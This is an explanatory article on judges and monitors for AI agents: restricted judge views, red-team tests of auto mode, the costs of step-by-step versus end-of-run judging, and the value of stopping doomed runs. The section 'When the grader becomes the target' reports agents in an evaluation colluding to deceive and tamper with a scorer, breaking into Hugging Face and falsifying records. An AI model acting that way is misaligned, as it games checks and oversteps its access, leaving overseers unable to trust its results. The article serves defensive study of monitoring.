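Auto mode withholds the agent's explanations and the tool results from its judge so that the judge can't be influenced by them. Anthropic argues that the judge seldom needs the tool results. For example, an agent that tries to send passwords to an unknown address is acting against the user's wishes, whatever it read beforehand.

Chrome's judge has an even narrower view. It receives only a description of the proposed action, without any unfiltered web content, so a web page can't plant instructions directly in the judge's input. Parker accepts that this gives the judge less context, but points out that its task is simpler than the agent's, since it only has to approve or reject the action. Web pages could still influence the judge indirectly, because the agent that proposes the action has read them.

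Hiding tool results from the judge does not protect the agent, which has to read them to do its work. Auto mode has a separate detector that scans the results and adds a warning if something looks like planted instructions. To succeed, an injection must get past the detector, redirect the agent, and lead to an action that the judge accepts. The judge never reads the text that misled the agent, so it is less likely to make the same mistake.

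Outcome judges can get similar protection by grading in a new conversation that contains the work but not the agent's reasoning. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a new conversation by having ten models rate their own code changes and other actions, either in a new conversation or in the one where they had just produced them. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct in the original conversation.

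On coding tasks, when models rated their own changes in a new conversation, the ratings separated working changes from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its change in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it rated the change in the same response. In a test where planted instructions had led a model to write unsafe code, reviewing the code in the original conversation made approval five times as likely.

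Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the work made little difference, so the bias seems to come from the conversation and not from knowing who wrote it. More reasoning didn't reliably remove the bias. The bias was weaker or absent when another model or a person had written the work. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on other people's code could therefore overestimate how well it will review its own.

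A fresh context removes the agent's account of its work, but it doesn't give the judge different knowledge or habits. The outcome grader in Claude Managed Agents runs on the same model as the agent. If that model misunderstands an accounting rule, for example, the grader may accept the agent's mistake even though it hasn't read the agent's reasoning.

The main drawback of a restricted view is that the judge loses evidence about where information came from. Suppose the support desk's eligibility check authorises a refund of $68 after a restocking fee, but the agent refunds $80. A judge that reads tool calls without their results can confirm that the agent ran the check before paying, but it can't detect that the check authorised only $68. As in the earlier example of the cancelled job, it also can't determine whether the agent looked up the order number or guessed it. Mohammadi's step-checking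 judge caught every excessive refund, but it had access to the tool results.

Hiding the agent's reasoning can also make a judge less accurate. In *Gaming the Judge*, the share of the agent's real successes that several judges recognised fell by up to 13 points without the reasoning. Anthropic found the opposite for auto mode, whose judge did better on overeager actions with the restricted view. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A judge may need to know why the agent clicked something to tell whether a web task succeeded, but it can often tell what a command would do from the command itself.

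Trusted software can supply some of the missing evidence. Auto mode's software now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, and tells the judge. The judge therefore doesn't have to rely on the agent, which could claim that a public site was private. The same approach would work for the refund. The payment software could give the judge the authorised amount as a number, with no text from the customer or the agent.

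### Tests of auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public.

Apollo Research retested the judge on other attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. If the old version had also missed 12 percent of the unseen attacks, the new one would have missed about 8 percent, so most of the improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic hadn't prepared for.

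The 7 percent miss rate applies to attacks designed to find the judge's weaknesses. Anthropic says these attacks were more malicious than anything its models would do unprompted, and that the figure isn't the miss rate in real use. The published results omit the false-alarm rate before and after the changes, so part of the improvement could have come from making the judge stricter.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, to run a prompt injection evaluation. The evaluation tested 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts, on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available in mid-July 2026. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an action that would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

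| Agent and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude models with auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models without auto mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without auto-review | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode. But the models resisted nearly every attack without it too, with an average attack success rate of 0.09 percent. That rate is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts (720 per model). Auto mode could therefore have prevented only about two successful attacks, and a drop from two to zero could easily be chance. The result provides little evidence about the judge, though it is good evidence that the models resist these attacks.

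In the Codex tests, attacks succeeded 69 percent less often with auto-review than without it. In OpenAI's tests in April, auto-review denied 99.3 percent of the artificial injection cases in three main categories. The difference between these results may be due to harder attacks, different software versions, or harmful actions that never reached the judge. OpenAI also released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, so the 5.83 percent figure may be out of date.

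Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the reported results, so none of the tested models faced attacks tuned to its own weaknesses. A determined attacker might tune them that way. The ten attempts at each scenario may also often end the same way. If they always did, the test would amount to 72 independent attempts, and zero successes in 72 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 4 percent on similar scenarios.

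*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that it worked 80 percent of the time. In a few runs, the agent noticed the intrusion and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up. A false alarm at that moment is far more harmful than one that delays routine work.

The attack didn't depend on the agent following planted instructions, as one reader pointed out to Willison, so it doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs result. But it shows that resistance to one kind of attack is poor evidence of resistance to another. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach. Willison agrees. These restrictions limit the damage even when the agent and the judge are both wrong.

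### When the grader becomes the target

An outcome judge decides whether an agent has succeeded, so an agent that aims to pass has a reason to influence the judge. This may be easier than doing the task, and if the task is impossible, it may be the only way to pass. An agent can also try to influence a step judge, but it gains more from influencing an outcome judge, whose single verdict covers the whole run.

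According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the independent evaluator METR, agents in a July 2026 OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation worked together to find ways to deceive or tamper with the evaluation's automated scorer, and they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR found small-scale falsified records in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined.

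Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that the evaluation's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Removing tasks that can't be solved honestly would take away much of the reason to attack the scorer, though developers can't always tell in advance which tasks those are.

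Developers can also keep the judge and its evidence out of the agent's reach. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a similar separation in Claude Managed Agents. The software that calls the model runs outside the sandbox where the agent's code executes, and it records every model call, tool call and result in an append-only log. For a coding task, a developer can run the final tests from a clean copy the agent could never edit.

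An in-process judge could protect the outcome judge by blocking attempts to reach it. The evaluation ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later applied auto-review to a sample of the runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. But the agents in those runs never received a refusal. They might have stopped or tried other approaches if auto-review had been active.

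The agents' reasoning would also have exposed them, because they wrote openly about trying to deceive the scorer. Auto mode's judge would have missed that evidence, since it doesn't see the agent's reasoning. Anthropic considers the two kinds of monitoring complementary. A monitor that reads the reasoning can detect harmful intent behind an action that looks harmless, and a judge that reads only actions can block a harmful action even if the agent has hidden its intent.

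## What judging costs

An outcome judge reads a run once, after it ends, so there is one charge for processing the text. If an in-process judge rules at every step, the opening steps may be charged for hundreds of times, unless the judge reads less of the record or the provider discounts text the judge has read before.

### Reading once or at every step

Providers of language models charge by the token, both for the text a model reads (input) and for the text it writes (output). Suppose a run has 200 steps and each adds 1,500 tokens to the record. A run reviewer that reads the full record once reads 300,000 tokens. An in-process judge that rereads everything at each step reads 1,500 tokens at the first step, 3,000 at the second and 300,000 at the last, which adds up to

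1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 1,500 × (200 × 201) / 2 ≈ 30 million tokens

For n steps of s tokens each, the judge reads s × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total, so the total grows with the square of the run's length. This is (n + 1)/2 times as many tokens as in a single reading of the whole run, or 3.5 times as many for the six-step refund and about 100 times as many for the 200-step run.

The agent also usually rereads its own record before each action, so a judge that runs on the same model and sees everything at every step roughly doubles the cost of reading. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that adding planning and a check on each action multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8, though the planning accounts for part of the increase.

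In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the decisive mistake in failed runs by teams of agents. It either read the whole record at once or went through it step by step until it found a mistake. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) gives token counts for both methods. On runs of at most 10 steps, going step by step took 12 percent more tokens than a single reading. On a second set, with runs of up to 130 steps, it took four times as many. On that second set, going step by step raised the share of cases in which the judge named the right step from 4 to 8 percent, but lowered the share in which it named the responsible agent from 57 to 36 percent.

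### What caching saves

Most of those 30 million tokens are text the judge has already read. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the processed text for a short time and charges less when a new request begins with the same text. As of early December 2026, repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price on most Claude models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*.

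In the example, 0.3 million tokens are new and 29.85 million are repeats. If repeats are billed at a tenth of the ordinary price, they cost as much as 3 million ordinary tokens, which brings the total to about 3.3 million. The total falls to 1.8 million if repeats are billed at a twentieth of the ordinary price, and to 1.05 million at a fortieth. Storing new text for five minutes costs 25 percent extra, which adds less than 0.1 million to the total.

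At current prices, the input for the 200-step run would cost the following, before the judge's instructions and output.

| Model | One reading at the end | Every step, no caching | Every step, with caching | Every step, last five steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2.40 | $241 | $8.97 | $11.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.20 | $121 | $7.47 | $5.94 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.15 | $13.75 | $1.50 | $0.15 |

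On Fable 5.2, rereading the entire run from the cache costs less than reading only the last five steps. The cache works only when a request starts with the same text as an earlier one, and a sliding window starts at a different step each time, so its text is charged at full price. On Haiku 5.5, the window costs a tenth as much as rereading the entire run, partly because that model's prices rise fivefold once a request exceeds 100,000 tokens.

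Caching lowers the cost without changing how it grows. Even at a tenth of the price, repeated text costs more in total than new text once a run passes about 21 steps. The discount also lapses if the stored text goes unused for five minutes. If the agent runs a ten-minute test suite at step 150, the next check incurs the full price of all 225,000 tokens, plus the surcharge. Storing text for an hour avoids this but doubles the price of new text.

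Two other prices make a single late verdict cheaper. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50 percent discount for requests that can wait, so the final reading on Opus 5.5 could cost 60 cents. A gate can't use this discount, because the agent is waiting for its answer. Output costs five times as much as input. If a judge writes 300 tokens of reasoning at each of the 200 steps, the reasoning alone costs as much as reading the whole run once.

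### Ways to spend less

The simplest way to save tokens is to skip harmless actions. If the judge checks only every fifth step but still reads the whole record each time, the total falls from 30 million tokens to about 6 million, or the equivalent of 0.9 million if repeated tokens are billed at a tenth of the price. However, the developer gets no verdict on the skipped steps and has to know in advance which kinds of action are harmless. That requirement is a weak point of auto mode's exemption for edits to project files.

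A developer can also run a cheap check on everything and a costly one only on what the cheap check flags. If the two cost c₁ and c₂ per action, and the first passes on a share q, then

expected cost per action = c₁ + q × c₂

Running a costly check only on the actions that a first check flags has an average cost of c₁ + qc₂ per action, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second checks and q is the share of actions flagged. This is less than the cost of running the second check on everything as long as c₁ is less than (1 − q)c₂. Suppose the second check costs ten times as much as the first, and q is 8.5 percent, the share of ordinary tool calls that auto mode's first check flagged in Anthropic's test. The average cost is then 1.85c₁ instead of 10c₁. However, the miss rate is higher than if the second check ran on everything. A stricter first check lowers the miss rate but also raises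 q, which reduces the saving.

If the judge reads only a short window of recent steps each time, the number of tokens it reads grows in proportion to the run's length. Reading the last five steps at each of 200 steps takes about 1.5 million tokens. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor that reads the last three steps at every third step, starting at step 5. This monitor reads nearly every step once, so over 200 steps it would read about 0.3 million tokens, the same as a single reading at the end.

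A judge that sees only a window of recent steps misses older evidence, and how much that matters depends on the question it has to answer. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor that reads the task description and the last eight steps, then predicts whether a coding agent will fail. Adding a summary of the whole run made the monitor worse in most tests. In one setting, removing the task description cut the share of failing runs it caught from 58 to 49 percent. A window suits a refund gate less well, because the eligibility check may have happened before the window begins. Software can keep that information available by putting a short list of permissions and completed checks at the top of every request.

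The last option is to check several actions at once. With ten per check, a judge that rereads everything needs 20 readings and about 3.2 million tokens, which saves roughly as much as caching at a tenth of the price. But the agent then has to either plan ten actions without seeing any results or run all ten before the judge rules on the first. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, found that longer batches made judges reject more actions, both good and bad, without making them better at telling the two apart.

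### The cost of building a judge

A developer who uses a prompted language model as a judge still needs some labelled runs to measure the judge's errors. Training a judge takes many more labels, and the price of a label depends on what it describes.

An outcome label requires only one verdict per run, which a test suite can often supply. Liang and colleagues got more training examples from such labels by applying each run's final result to the earlier parts of the run. Runs on 4,867 tasks gave them 61,315 examples. The labels are crude, since a sensible first step still counts as a sign of failure if the run later fails. Training on them raised one model's average AUROC, measured among points in runs with similar spending so far, from 0.49 to 0.61, which is better than guessing but still weak.

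Labelling steps by hand takes far more work. In a study by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs, or about 27 minutes per run, even though they marked only the decisive mistake in each. At that pace, labelling one run for each of the 4,867 tasks would take about 2,200 hours. The experts were also initially unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

The automatic alternative is to estimate the chance of success after each step from repeated restarts. *Termination Lag* (2026) cites a study that does this with coding agents. Continuations from early steps are nearly full runs and those from late steps are short, so the average is half a run. Eight continuations from each of 200 steps therefore cost

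8 × 200 × ½ = 800 full runs

to label a single run. The cost in tokens is higher still, about 1,060 runs' worth of reading without caching, because the late steps that appear in most continuations have the longest records to reread.

The labels are still noisy. If the true chance of success is 50 percent, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so a step that changes the chance by 10 points would usually be too small to detect. Cutting the standard error to 5 points would take 100 continuations per step, or about 10,000 full runs. Developers can do fewer continuations by sampling a few steps per run, but the method only works if they can restore the agent's environment to an earlier state.

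Wang and colleagues found a cheaper way to label steps in software tasks. They replayed the agent's recorded commands in a fresh copy of the project and ran the tests at each point to count how many of the initially failing tests now passed. This requires no further work from the agent, but it depends on having tests that register partial progress.

### Delay

A gate makes the agent wait at every check. In *MCAIR* (2026), calls to a language model judge took one to three seconds on average for records of up to about 5,000 tokens. At that speed, 200 checks would add three to ten minutes to a run. That hardly matters for a coding task that runs overnight, but a customer waiting for a six-step refund would notice an extra 6 to 18 seconds.

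*MCAIR* uses a much faster judge, a probe that reads the agent's internal activations instead of its text. Once it has the activations, the probe takes less than 0.2 milliseconds. Only developers with access to the model's internals can use such a probe. Developers can also avoid the delay by running the judge while the agent continues working, but the verdicts may then arrive late.

### When stopping a run pays

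Against these costs stand the computation a judge saves by ending doomed runs and the damage it prevents, which an outcome judge would find too late. Compared with letting every run finish, a judge that can stop runs pays for itself if, on average per run,

G + p(1 − m)H > J + D + (1 − p)fV

- G is the computation that early stops save.
- p is the share of runs that would fail, and m is the share of those that the judge misses.
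- H is the average damage that a stopped run would have gone on to do.
- J is the cost of judging, and D is the cost of the delay.
- f is the share of successful runs that the judge stops, and V is the value of a successful result.

Wang and colleagues' results supply most of these numbers. They ran a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B on 100 test tasks, five times each, and set their monitor to stop about 5 percent of successful runs. The published percentages imply the following counts:

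| | Runs |
|---|---|
| Would succeed | 333 |
| Would fail | 167 |
| Failing runs stopped | 51 |
| Successful runs stopped | 16 |

Stopping these 67 runs saved 20.4 percent of the agent's tokens, equal to 102 average runs. The monitor, which has 0.6 billion parameters, used at most 0.6 percent as much computation as the agent, or 3 runs' worth. Ignoring delay and damage, the developer gains 99 runs' worth of computation and loses 16 successes. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if a success is worth less than the computation of about 6.2 average runs (99/16).

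If a run costs $2, the break-even value of a success is about $12, and a working software repair is probably worth more than that to the person who asked for it. If a success is worth ten runs, the judge is worthwhile only if each failing run it stops would also have done damage worth at least 1.2 runs. The judge is more useful to a developer with more tasks than computing budget, such as one collecting training data. It reduces the computation per success from 1.50 runs to 1.27, so the computation saved could produce more successes on other tasks than the 16 lost.

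A simple step limit can save some of these tokens without a judge. In the same test, stopping runs based only on their length saved 11.4 percent of tokens at the same false-alarm target, so the monitor added only the other 9 points. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly point out that a monitor that recognises hard tasks but not bad attempts needs the first part of every run to estimate something the developer could have estimated before the run started. Early stopping also saves little on short runs. In *BAGEN*, it saved almost nothing on search tasks, which usually ended before the agent recognised that it would fail.

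The cost of judging can by itself determine whether an in-process judge is worth using. Liang and colleagues compared their trained monitor, StopLoss, with general language models that read the same three-step windows. The table covers 425 software repair tasks for each agent, and its last column accounts for the cost of running the judge and the successes lost by using it.

| Agent | Judge | Judge's bill | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Change in cost per success |
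|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | $0.44 | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | $33.20 | 91.8% | 20.2% | +116.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | $0.44 | 100% | 0% | +0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | $127.13 | 95.7% | 32.3% | +34.7% |

Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor of failure in the study, but using it still raised the cost of each success by a third. StopLoss was cheap enough to pay for itself on one agent, but it never stopped a run on the other, so it saved nothing there. On a harder benchmark with more expensive runs, StopLoss cut Luna's cost per success by 24 percent but lost 28 percent of the successes, which is a poor trade for anyone who needs those particular tasks done. The study also charged full price for text that an agent rereads, without the discount from caching, so it probably overstates the cost of a run's late steps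 and the savings from stopping early.

These figures exclude the damage a judge can prevent. A judge that saves no computation can still be worth its cost if it stops an agent from deleting a production database even once.

### When outcome judging is expensive

Judging at the end takes little compute when one model reads a short reply or one program checks a database. It takes more when the judge has to read long conversations for several purposes. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), judging a shopping agent after each trial took about 90,000 tokens, more than a fifth of what the agent used. Checking for invented facts and incorrect tool calls took the most tokens, and both checks involve long conversations full of tool results.

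A grader that uses tools is an agent too, so the amount it reads grows in the same way. If it takes 40 steps of 1,500 tokens to inspect the work, it reads 1.2 million tokens before any discount, four times as many as reading the 200-step run once. Anthropic also charges $10 per thousand web searches and, beyond a free allowance, 5 cents an hour for running code, but the reading will often cost more than these tools.

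The extra inspection doesn't always justify its cost. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for judges that check citations, found that tool-using versions cost two to five times as much as a single model call without a proportional gain. More expensive models didn't always raise fewer false alarms either. The most expensive one ranked in the middle, while one of the cheapest had the second-lowest rate.

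When judging leads the agent to revise its work, the revision adds to the cost. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking finished work, using seven coding models on two benchmarks. When the software rejected the agent's first claim to be finished and prompted it to keep checking, total costs rose to 1.48 to 1.76 times the original, and success rates rose by 2 to 6 points. When a separate, cheaper model inspected the work and reported faults, total costs were 1.00 to 1.25 times the original, including revisions, and success rates rose by 4 to 10 points. Letting the inspecting model also read the whole run raised that model's cost by 29 to 43 percent without consistently improving the results.

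Further rounds of review brought diminishing returns. On the command-line benchmark, a second review raised the success rate from 62.7 to 65.6 percent but doubled the reviewer's token use. The third and fourth reviews together added only half a percentage point. Four reviewers who worked separately and delivered their findings together did almost as well as four successive rounds. This reduced the total cost by 19 percent because the agent revised its work only once.
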